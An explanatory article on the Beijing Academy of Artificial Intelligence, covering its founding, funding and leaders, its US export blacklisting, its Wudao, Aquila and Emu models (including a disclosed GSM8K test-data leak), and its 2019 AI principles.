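# Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence: its models, AI principles and safety work

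## How BAAI was founded, funded and led

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Chinese sources also call the Zhiyuan Institute, is a non-profit research institute in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district. It was founded in November 2018 and is backed by China's science ministry and the city government. BAAI built some of the first large AI models in China, issued a set of AI principles in 2019 and co-hosted a meeting in 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on limits for AI. It has been on a United States trade blacklist since March 2025.

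A large model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Its parameters are the internal numbers adjusted during training. A token, the unit such a model processes and predicts, is a piece of a word or, in some models, a coded patch of an image or video. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters so anyone can download and run it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

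Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can, but definitions vary. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, sets a low bar. In a 2026 interview, published in English by Geopolitechs as *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that if AGI means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as humans do, "I believe we already have it". Under a stricter definition that requires self-awareness, he thinks AGI has not arrived, or that whether it has is at least an open question.

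### The founding

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, attended, according to the Peking University notice *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). On the same day, the city issued the Zhiyuan Action Plan, which gave the institute its name and purpose.

The Zhiyuan plan was a local response to the central government's 2017 AI development plan, which called on local authorities to build clusters of AI companies and laboratories but left the details to them. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the four tasks that Beijing's science commissioner, Xu Qiang, assigned to the Zhiyuan plan: build an open-source platform for AI, set up a joint laboratory that would also take on basic ethical questions,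 find and train elite researchers, and make Beijing a global meeting place for the field. Officials released no major document setting out the plan. They also gave it no targets of its own to be judged against, a weakness that DigiChina pointed out at the time.

Accounts differ a little on who founded the institute. DigiChina credits the science ministry and the municipal government. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) says the same two bodies gave "guidance" to the plan, while a later account from the Beijing Municipal Government says the city's science commission and Haidian district launched BAAI. Deng also describes the institute as directed and supported by the city and the district. The most likely reading is that the ministry lent its authority and the two local governments set up the institute.

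According to DigiChina, the coalition around BAAI included Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, along with companies such as Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. BAAI was meant to be a place where academics and companies worked together, supported by government money and data. It began with four research areas (the mathematics of AI, machine learning, chips and system design, and information search) and two centres. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, ran the open data centre, and Zeng Yi ran the ethics and safety centre, which wrote the Beijing AI Principles.

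### Legal form and money

When Washington blacklisted it, BAAI described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution", though Beijing's city government had launched it. Deng calls BAAI a "new research and development institution", set up after similar ones for brain research and quantum information. The national guidance on such institutes, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见* (2019), describes independent legal bodies with several kinds of investor, modern management and flexible hiring. They may register as companies, public institutions or privately run non-enterprise units, and BAAI's description of itself matches the last of these. "Private" here refers to the form of registration and doesn't mean that the state is uninvolved. Under the same guidance, whoever sets up an institute answers for it, must secure what it needs to operate and can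 close it.

It is less clear who picks BAAI's leaders. Deng reports that Huang was appointed as the first dean but does not say who appointed him. In *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系*, a paper on how Chinese research institutes govern themselves, Xu, Ding and Liu (2025) write that non-state institutes mostly have a director who answers to a council, while directors of state-owned institutes work under the leadership of a Communist Party committee. BAAI has a chairman and a separate head, which looks like the council model, but this is an inference from the titles and does not show who chooses the council.

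BAAI's budget has no reliable public figure. Some web profiles quote large sums but give no source. The nearest official document is the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2026年度部门预算信息公开*, the yearly budget statement of the city body that sets up and manages institutes of this type. The commission planned to spend about 10.3 billion yuan in 2026, up nearly 9 per cent on the year before, and gave more support for these institutes as one reason for the rise. The statement's text does not break out BAAI's share. The total is therefore a very loose upper limit on what BAAI could receive through this channel, since it also covers basic research grants and much else across the city.

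The terms of the support are easier to establish than the amount. Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) describes long-term funding for the city's ten new-type institutes, freedom for researchers to choose their directions and spend their funds, and reviews tied to distant milestones. Huang also mentions "relatively stable funding".

### Leaders, scholars and start-ups

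Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft Research Asia, was the founding chairman. Huang, who then led Peking University's computer science department, became the first head in November 2018 and still held the post in January 2020. Zhang was on the board in July 2022, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, profiled BAAI in *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Wang Zhongyuan, the present head, had taken over by June 2024. A photograph in Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* shows him in that role at the institute's annual conference. Huang was chairman by the time of the 2026 interview, and he has been either head or chairman for most of BAAI's existence.

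BAAI's first big programme, the Zhiyuan Scholars plan, paid researchers who worked elsewhere. It aimed to take in 300 leading Chinese AI researchers over three years and give each a generous stipend, plus research money and data to use as they saw fit. DigiChina reports Huang as saying that scholars could pursue any project not on an unpublished "negative list". By January 2020 the plan had accepted 47 established researchers and 18 rising ones. Only four of the 65 worked in the private sector.

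The programme seems to have stayed well short of its target of 300. Three years after the founding, the Beijing Municipal Government counted 94 part-time scholars at BAAI. That figure may leave out people whose terms had ended, so it is an imperfect measure of progress towards the target. BAAI had begun by funding professors, but by then it employed more people than it sponsored, with a full-time research and engineering team of more than 160 according to the same account.

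BAAI has a reputation for nurturing Chinese AI start-ups, but there is little documentary evidence for it. The strongest evidence is that Tang Jie, who ran BAAI's open-data centre, was also among the founders of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua and develops large models. His two roles don't show which staff, code or models passed between BAAI and Zhipu, and Tsinghua has at least as strong a claim to have produced the company. A photograph in The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) is weaker evidence of BAAI's ties to start-ups. It shows Wang on stage at BAAI's 2024 conference with the chief executives of Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest. By January 2026 Zhipu and Moonshot were on a list of China's fifty leading AI companies, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026).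 Sixteen of the 19 Beijing firms on the list were in Haidian, where BAAI is also based, but this doesn't show how much BAAI contributed to their success.

Huang argues that BAAI fills a gap between professors and companies. A professor who wants to build a complete system must first raise money and assemble a team, he says, and after a year of that the technology may have moved on. Companies have the money but prefer methods that others have already tested. He says BAAI can back an unproven technical idea, and once the approach works, companies will "naturally follow" with far larger sums.

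Huang's argument holds up fairly well for universities. BAAI had a standing team of 160 within three years, more than a professor's laboratory can normally keep. The argument is weaker for companies, because several were also building very large models in 2021, the year BAAI released Wudao 2.0, its model with more than a trillion parameters. Hannas and colleagues list examples from the same months. Alibaba's research arm announced a trillion-parameter model in June and one ten times larger five months later. Baidu and the state-supported Pengcheng Lab launched a model of 260 billion parameters in July, and Huawei had worked with the same lab and Peking University on one of 200 billion. Huang could reply that these companies were scaling up only after OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that this worked, but the same was true of BAAI. His argument fits better with Emu, the institute's later family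 of models, which treats text, images and video alike as tokens to predict, at a time when most developers used separate methods for each.

### The Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US government added BAAI to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. In the legal text, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of obtaining or trying to obtain American goods to help modernise China's armed forces. It also says they developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

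In the rule, officials make this accusation against the two organisations jointly. They do not specify who built the models and who built the chips, or name any model, purchase or military customer. They treated the two together possibly because the company's listed office is on the same floor of the same building as one of BAAI's. The legal threshold is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts that the government need not publish. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

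Under the listing, anyone who wants to send BAAI any item covered by US export rules needs a licence, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. (The other ten organisations in the same rule, mostly makers of servers and supercomputers, face a flat policy of denial.) The licence requirement also covers some goods made outside the United States, which matters because factories in Asia make most advanced AI chips, often with American technology. The listing does not forbid BAAI to publish papers or release models.

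BAAI immediately called the decision "without any factual basis" and asked Washington to withdraw it, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also said that its research is open to the public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, as reported by Cheng (2025) in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. Neither point fully answers the charge, because a laboratory can publish its models and still do defence work, and an army can use a published model just as anyone else can. But the US government has published nothing that would let outsiders check its military allegation.

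BAAI was one of about 80 organisations that the US listed that day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), presents the additions as aimed at China's capabilities as well as at particular conduct. The bureau had already added Zhipu's main company in January under a separate rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

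### From the largest model to open tools

A shortage of American chips makes FlagOS, BAAI's open-source system for running AI models on different makers' chips, more valuable. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips and rely on Nvidia's software. To move a model to another maker's chip, engineers usually have to rewrite the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, then tune them again for speed. China has many chip makers, each with its own software, so engineers have to repeat this work for each one. FlagOS is meant to let developers write for a common layer, which translates their code for each kind of chip.

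BAAI began this work before the blacklisting. By 2022 it was running a computing platform, Jiuding, that supported chips of different designs and supplied compilers for them (programs that turn code into a chip's own instructions). It had also released FlagAI, a free toolkit for training and running large models, and it groups its open software under the name FlagOpen. FlagOS 2.0 followed on 27 March 2026 at a technology forum in Beijing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) covers the event but does not give the number of chips or manufacturers that the new version supports.

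In 2021 the city celebrated BAAI for a model of record size, and five years later for FlagOS, a piece of shared software infrastructure. Huang's account of the institute suggests that BAAI had little reason to compete on size once companies were spending far more than it could on a proven method. The change also returns BAAI to its original purpose. Xinhua reported in 2018 that the institute was meant to build an open AI service platform, and an open-source platform came first among Xu Qiang's four tasks. DigiChina counted the lack of a widely used Chinese machine-learning framework among the gaps that the Zhiyuan plan was supposed to fill, and warned that a framework succeeds only if many people adopt it. FlagOS also depends on wide adoption, which a launch announcement can't demonstrate.

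### How Western analysts see its ties to the state

No serious Western account treats BAAI as independent of government. DigiChina calls it government-backed and describes its founding as typical of Chinese administration, in which the central government sets a direction and local officials decide how to carry it out. It also describes a good deal of freedom within that system, summarising the strategy as providing space and money and letting "the experts handle the rest", within certain limits on research areas.

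Hannas and colleagues are warier. They describe state involvement in Chinese AI as "ubiquitous" and Chinese planners as aware of AI's role in war, and they list BAAI among some 30 organisations whose progress towards general AI the United States should monitor. In their profile of BAAI, they emphasise its plans to combine neuroscience with computing to reach "strong artificial intelligence". They classify it under brain-inspired research, which is slightly odd because its best-known product, Wudao, was a conventional large model. The profile contains no accusation of military work, but the Commerce Department made one three years later.

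Chinese documents offer some support for the warier view. A draft city plan, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, counts new-type institutes among Beijing's "strategic" scientific forces, alongside universities and leading companies. In the list of duties in its 2026 budget, the commission puts managing such institutes in the same item as work on military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and defence users. The commission, which supervises BAAI, therefore has a defence-related task, but the budget does not show whether BAAI has ever been part of it.

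The sharpest disagreement is over how to treat an institute like BAAI. The Commerce Department worries about what American technology might help BAAI build, but a month after the listing, The Wire China argued that blacklisting the institute would make it harder for countries to work together on the risks of AI.

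## The models from Wudao to Emu and how they performed

Wudao 2.0 made BAAI known abroad, but it is the model outsiders have had the least chance to test. The later Aquila and Emu models are far smaller, but their results are much easier to judge because BAAI published their weights and detailed technical papers.

### Wudao

Wudao grew out of joint work with Tsinghua University. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough language model could do a new task after seeing only a few examples. But its training text was mostly English, and OpenAI kept the parameters private. That December, Chinese researchers released a Chinese counterpart with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 100 gigabytes of text. Their report, *CPM* (2020), describes it as the largest Chinese language model they knew of, and they published the code and parameters.

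CogView followed in 2021. It represented images as tokens and generated pictures from written descriptions by predicting those tokens one after another, a method BAAI used again three years later in Emu3. Tang Jie worked on both CogView and Wudao. BAAI also assembled WuDaoCorpora, about three terabytes of Chinese text for training such models, and released about 200 gigabytes of it.

Wudao 1.0, a family of models launched in March 2021, included Wen Hui, which could write poems and produce captioned images and videos. According to Tsinghua University, BAAI said that Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine's work from a person's, showed near-human performance in poetry. The significance of that result depends on who the judges were and which poems they saw.

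BAAI announced Wudao 2.0 on 1 June 2021. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that it had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer. Western coverage tended to compare it with GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called Wudao "a full ten times larger". Wudao did have ten times as many parameters, but the two models use their parameters so differently that the comparison is misleading.

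### Why 1.75 trillion parameters is less than it sounds

Wudao 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike GPT-3, which is a dense model that uses all of its parameters to process every token. *HetuMoE* (2022) explains that a mixture-of-experts model has a pool of sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network that assigns each token to a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, while computation per token stays almost constant.

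When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the gating network gives every expert a score. Only the top one or two experts process the token, and the model adds up their results, giving more weight to the higher score. With two experts the output is

g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the list of numbers representing the token, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the two experts' results, and g₁ and g₂ are the weights. The other experts do nothing for that token, though they may handle the next one.

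A hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters used for every token, plus 100 experts of 1 billion each, has 101 billion parameters in total. If each token goes to two experts, the model uses only 3 billion parameters to process it, about 3 per cent of the total. A dense model of the same size would use all 101 billion and need over thirty times as much computation per token.

Wudao 2.0's builders at Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group described its design in a 2022 post on a later model, *GLM-130B*. They had started with a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts to reach 1.75 trillion. If each expert was a copy of the same part of the original model, as is usual, it had about 3.6 billion parameters. A token would then have passed through 4.8 billion parameters with one expert, or about 8.4 billion with two. This estimate suggests that GPT-3 applied at least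 twenty times as many parameters to each token as Wudao 2.0 did.

The other parameters can still be useful, since different experts can store different knowledge. A mixture-of-experts model can perform much better than the small dense model inside it. But Tsinghua KEG also wrote that such models do not perform as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters. Comparing Wudao fairly with GPT-3 would have required test results.

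Developers now often publish both total and active parameter counts. When the Chinese company iFlytek released Spark-X2.6 in October 2026, it reported 293 billion parameters in total and 30 billion active per token, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026).

### What outsiders could check

The best-documented part of Wudao 2.0 is FastMoE, the software used to train it. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *FastMoE* that the only earlier system able to train mixture-of-experts models with trillions of parameters relied on Google's own chips and software. FastMoE ran on ordinary graphics processors with PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit, and could spread a model's experts across many machines. They released the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

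In an interview, Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0*, Tang called FastMoE a "cornerstone" of Wudao 2.0 but said it did not yet support load balancing, which keeps the gating network from sending most tokens to a few experts. Without load balancing, many experts can receive little training data, so their parameters add to the total without adding much ability. It is unknown whether this happened in Wudao 2.0.

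BAAI never released the full 1.75-trillion-parameter Wudao 2.0 model or published a technical paper with a full set of test results for it. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on a competing training system, noted seven months after the launch that results from large-scale, end-to-end training with FastMoE were still not available. The parameter count is believable because the builders explained how they reached it and published the tools, but there is much less reason to believe that Wudao 2.0 was better than GPT-3.

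For its next big model, GLM-130B, the Tsinghua group chose a dense design with less than a thirteenth of Wudao's parameters, because it wanted high accuracy and a model that people could run on a single server. By July 2022 GLM-130B scored 44.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 0.9 points above GPT-3. The group published the weights so that others could repeat the tests. It also admitted that the model was undertrained, since by one estimate a model of that size needed ten times as much text.

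The credits for GLM-130B list Tang as project leader, affiliated with Tsinghua and BAAI, and Zhipu as the sponsor that provided the computing power. This is firmer evidence of BAAI's links with Zhipu than Tang's work for both organisations. FastMoE has a similar link to Moonshot AI, which its co-author Yang Zhilin later founded. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which anyone can download and which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above Wudao's total. CCTV News' *AI“大脑”上新！国产人工智能开启实用“能办事”时代* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world.

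### Aquila and the leaked maths test

In 2023, BAAI turned to Aquila, a series of smaller language models that it could give away. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the second generation, which works in Chinese and English and comes in sizes of 7, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models with a system that tracks each model's progress and lets engineers adjust the data along the way.

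In October 2023 BAAI said that, in its own subjective evaluation, an updated chat version of the 34-billion-parameter model was close to or better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Within weeks BAAI had to withdraw one of Aquila2's scores because the training data had included the questions from GSM8K, a widely used test of school-level maths word problems.

BAAI explained the leak in a note on the model's download page, *AquilaChat2-34B*. A team it had worked with several times had recommended a maths dataset of more than two million examples, which contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Staff removed duplicates and checked the data's quality but did not search it for test questions. BAAI presents the leak as its own discovery. The edit history of the base model's page, *Aquila2-34B*, shows that the note was added there on 16 November 2023.

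The entire test had leaked into that dataset, though it made up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. A model trained on the questions and answers can repeat an answer without being able to work it out. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to 40 per cent of the test. It gets that 40 per cent right from memory and solves half of the remaining 60 per cent, so it scores 70 per cent instead of 50, and the score alone is not enough to tell which answers it had memorised.

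BAAI removed the GSM8K result and searched all two trillion tokens of training data for questions from 21 other tests, including MMLU and its Chinese equivalents. The note lists these tests but not what the search found. It also doesn't mention retraining the model, so the correction seems to have changed only the published scores.

This was careless, but BAAI handled it fairly well. It named the test, counted the questions and explained which check it had skipped. Other developers have had the same problem. The Decoder later reported on a study of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose high maths scores fell sharply on newly written problems. The researchers also gave Qwen2.5 only the first 60 per cent of a problem to see whether it could supply the rest, which would be good evidence that the problem had been in its training data.

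Outsiders can run that kind of check on Aquila2 because the weights are public. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, also found the training code available and the sources of the main training data thoroughly described. It could not identify the examples BAAI used to teach the chat version to follow instructions.

### Emu3: one method for text, images and video

Emu3, released in September 2024, is BAAI's most original large model. It uses a single network of 8 billion parameters both to generate images and to answer questions about them, and like a language model, that network only predicts the next token (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Most image generators at the time used diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Models that answered questions about pictures usually joined a language model to a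 separately trained image-reading network. BAAI's present head, Wang Zhongyuan, and its chairman, Huang Tiejun, are among the senior leads in Emu3's credits.

Emu3 first has to turn a picture into tokens. A separate program, the tokeniser, divides it into small squares and matches each one to the closest entry in a learned "codebook" of 32,768 visual patterns. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels works out like this:

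- Each token covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels, so there are 512 ÷ 8 = 64 tokens across and 64 down.
- The whole picture takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens.

For video, the tokeniser encodes four frames in the same 4,096 tokens. Emu3 makes five-second clips at 24 frames a second, or 120 frames. At this resolution, a clip takes 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 tokens, just under the 131,072 that the model can handle at once.

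In training, the developers joined the tokens into one sequence made up of a caption, a line of text giving the picture's size, and then the picture. By predicting the next token, the model learned to draw what the caption described. In some of the data they put the caption after the picture, so the model also learned to describe pictures. They counted errors on visual tokens at half weight, because a picture has far more tokens than its caption and would otherwise have dominated the training.

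Wang and colleagues compared Emu3 with models built for a single task. The table gives some of their main results. Higher scores are better in every row, and the averages in the last row are calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Task and test | Emu3 | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Images from short prompts (GenEval) | 0.66, with rewritten prompts | SDXL 0.55; DALL-E 3 0.67, with rewritten prompts; Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
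| Images from long prompts (DPG-Bench) | 80.6 | SDXL 74.7; DALL-E 3 83.5 |
| Video from text (VBench) | 81.0 | OpenSora 1.2 79.8; Kling 81.9; Gen-3 82.3 |
| Questions about images (average of 12 tests) | 62.1 | LLaVA-1.6 61.7 |

The paper's summary describes Emu3 as "surpassing flagship models such as SDXL and LLaVA-1.6". This is a little generous, because on GenEval another AI model expanded the short prompts before Emu3 was given them, while SDXL was scored without that help. The human comparison is better evidence. Three people judged the results for each of 100 prompts, and Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as DALL-E 3.

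Emu3's lead over LLaVA-1.6 is tiny. It scored higher on seven of the paper's 15 image-question tests and lower on eight. It was much better at reading text and charts but clearly worse on some broader tests, such as MMBench, where it scored 58.5 against 67.4. The paper discloses that Emu3 was trained on images from the training sets related to seven of the 15 tests. The same was true of LLaVA-1.6 for five.

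In video, Emu3 came fifth out of 14 models. It had the most movement in its clips and the lowest score for human actions.

These results still support the paper's main idea. Earlier attempts to predict images token by token had mostly done far worse than diffusion. Meta's Chameleon, for example, scored 0.39 on GenEval. Emu3 roughly matched good specialised models from the year before, using one fairly small network and one training method. The best specialised models were still ahead, and the results did not show that Emu3's method was better. *Nature* published the Emu3 work in January 2026, after BAAI had released the model's successor.

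### Emu3.5

Emu3.5 came out in October 2025, seven months after the United States put BAAI on the Entity List. It has 34.1 billion parameters, about four times as many as Emu3. Each token from its new tokeniser covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512 picture takes 1,024 tokens, a quarter as many as with Emu3.

The bigger change was in the training data. For *Emu3.5*, BAAI's team (2025) collected about 63 million videos, some 790 years of footage, and turned them into sequences of still frames mixed with transcripts of the speech. The aim was for the model to learn how scenes change over time by predicting what comes next in each sequence. BAAI calls the result a world model, a term for AI that predicts how its surroundings will develop, including in response to actions. For example, Emu3.5 can illustrate a recipe step by step or show what a visitor to an imagined place would see after turning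 left.

Generating a large picture one token at a time is slow because a 1,024-by-1,024 image needs about 4,000 predictions in a row. The team gave the model extra training so it could start with a rough version of all the image tokens and refine them together over several rounds. The team reports that this makes image generation about 20 times faster with no loss of quality. According to the download page, BAAI's *Emu3.5*, the released weights did not include the speed-up, so a single picture could take several minutes.

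This faster method is a form of diffusion, the technique that Emu3 was supposed to make unnecessary. Emu3.5 also uses a diffusion model to turn its key frames into smooth video. BAAI trained Emu3 from scratch but started Emu3.5 from Alibaba's language model Qwen3. These were sensible engineering choices, but they make Emu3.5 weaker evidence that next-token prediction is enough on its own.

Emu3.5's reported scores were strong for its time. On ImgEdit, a test of picture editing, it scored 4.41 out of 5, against 4.28 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 4.35 for Alibaba's best editing model. It was particularly good at putting legible English text into pictures. It did worse than Google's model at keeping a person's face recognisable, and the pictures it made from the same prompt tended to look alike.

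The team also compared Emu3.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on longer tasks that mix words and pictures, using ChatGPT as the judge. Emu3.5 won 49 per cent of the comparisons on illustrated stories and lost 41 per cent, with the rest tied. It won by 67 per cent to 31 on planning the steps of a robot's task, and by 66 per cent to 35 on exploring imagined places. The larger margins deserve some caution because BAAI had trained Emu3.5 specifically on these tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is an image generator and editor. Some of the scenes in the exploration test also came from BAAI's own exploration data.

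There is less evidence on how well Emu3.5 understands pictures, because the paper's experiments almost all test how well it generates them and include nothing like the 15 question-answering tests for Emu3. Emu3.5 can handle only 32,768 tokens at once, enough for 32 small pictures or eight large ones with no text, while Kimi K3 and Spark-X2.6 can each handle about a million.

Emu3.5 was tested only against models from 2025 or earlier. It was probably among the best open image models when it was released, but image generation has improved quickly since then, and it is unlikely to match the leading systems of late 2026. It was never a serious competitor to the largest language models as a general assistant for writing, coding or reasoning.

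### Search, vision and robots

BAAI's most widely used models are the BGE (BAAI General Embedding) family, which are probably also its least famous. Embedding models turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "how to fix a flat tyre" can then find a page about repairing a punctured wheel, though the two share hardly any words. Companies use such models to find documents for a chatbot to draw on. AquilaChat2-34B, one of BAAI's language models, had 848 downloads in the month shown on its page, so a total in the millions for all BAAI models would mostly reflect BGE and be a poor measure of demand for its language models. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since a company's servers may fetch the same file many times.

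BAAI has also released EVA, a series of models for recognising what is in an image, and large open datasets. One dataset, Infinity-Instruct, has millions of instructions with responses, and the Emu3.5 team used about 8.9 million of them. BAAIWorm is a computer simulation of the nervous system and body of a tiny roundworm.

Since 2025 BAAI has focused more on robots. Its RoboBrain models use camera images and instructions to plan a robot's actions. At its conference on 12 June 2026 it introduced RoboBrain Orca, a new version that predicts the next physical state of a scene, and Physis-v0.1, a world model meant for many kinds of machine. Beijing Daily's *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (2026) illustrates the goal with a cup of water on the edge of a table: a robot should be able to predict that the cup may fall and break, and that a lid changes what happens to the water. The newspaper calls Physis the first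 general model of its kind in the world, but Wang Zhongyuan said that world models are still at an early stage and need much more research.

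## The Beijing AI Principles, the safety dialogues and the leaders' views

BAAI took a public position on the risks of advanced AI when it released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, six months after it opened and two years before it announced Wudao 2.0. Since then its leaders have signed three international statements on extreme risks from AI, and Huang Tiejun has also signed a call for a pause in development. None of these documents legally binds BAAI.

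### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI issued the principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Some coverage named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers because they belonged to the alliance, but the alliance endorsed the text, not the individual companies. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also ran BAAI's ethics and safety centre, led the drafting.

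The English text of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, has 15 principles in three parts. Seven are about research and development, and include respect for privacy and autonomy, less bias, and open platforms that stop any one company from monopolising AI. Three are about use. For example, users should understand the systems they operate, and the people affected should be able to give informed consent and withdraw their data. The other five are about governance, and include international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and caution over applications that could have a huge effect on jobs.

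BAAI has most visibly followed the principle on openness, by publishing the weights of Aquila and Emu. It is harder to tell whether anyone has followed the principle on controlling risks. Under that principle, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems, but it includes no test for when a system is controllable enough to release.

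The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This was unusual in 2019, as Zeng knew from his own earlier research. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and non-profit groups. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and AGI, and used a language tool to add words with similar meanings. They counted a topic as covered if any of its words appeared in a document. Most of the 27 documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence, and the paper recommended that future ones should.

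The Beijing AI Principles touch on all ten topics, but this means little because a single word is enough to count. A set of "harmonious" AI principles that Zeng had championed covered eight of the ten, though without much detail, as he acknowledged in his own paper. The project is more useful as a library, since its website lets readers search the documents and compare similar passages side by side.

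In September 2020 BAAI and its partners released a second set of principles, this one for children. *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, is stricter than the 2019 text. It says developers should obtain guardians' consent before collecting a child's data, let families erase it, and make clear to children when they are dealing with a machine. It also calls on governments to "severely punish" those who use AI to infringe children's rights. This time companies, including Xiaomi, the tutoring company TAL and the facial recognition software maker Megvii, endorsed the principles under their own names.

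### Enforcement and later Chinese rules

TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) gave the principles a mixed review. It considered them more substantive than those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had released the same week, and credited them for mentioning AGI and superintelligence. But it objected that they lacked concrete steps for implementation and were hard to take seriously while the Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities.

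The complaint about concrete steps applies to nearly every AI ethics code of the period, including Western ones, but the complaint about surveillance is more specific to China. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China, argues that the Chinese leadership sees no contradiction because it ranks security and stability above individual rights. BAAI has worked closely with companies in the surveillance business, including Megvii, one of its first partners in a joint laboratory. Megvii had an AI ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed has said he never joined.

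Zeng's side has a partial answer. One of the 15 principles calls for more detailed guidelines in each field, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, built an online tool that assesses an AI project for ethical and technical risks and automatically generates a report. The tool may help developers who are already willing to be careful, but it does nothing to restrain others.

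The principles may have had more effect through the government. In June 2019, weeks after their release, an expert group under the science ministry published eight national principles for "responsible AI". Zeng sat on the ministry's AI governance committee. The two documents have a good deal in common. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, points to the idea of harmony between people and machines, and DigiChina's *Translation* of the national text has sections on open collaboration and "agile governance" that resemble two of the Beijing principles. But the documents came out so close together that the two groups could have been drafting at the same time, and Zeng's presence in both would explain the overlap even if neither text influenced the other.

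Firmer rules came much later, on 2 April 2026, when the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on ethics review for AI. b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces them in machine translation. An earlier draft, translated by CSET, covered research and development that could pose ethical risks to health, human dignity or public order, among other things. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that newer guidelines cover the whole life of an AI system for the first time. By then, ideas such as fairness and transparency were too common in AI policy for anyone to reasonably trace them to one document from 2019.

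Zeng's career has moved away from BAAI. He signed the later safety statements under his titles at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other bodies, and by April 2025 he was the founding dean of the separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025).

### The BAAI Conference

BAAI has held a conference every year since 2019, when about 1,500 people attended. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) expressed doubt that the institute was adding much to technical research but was positive about its work on ethics.

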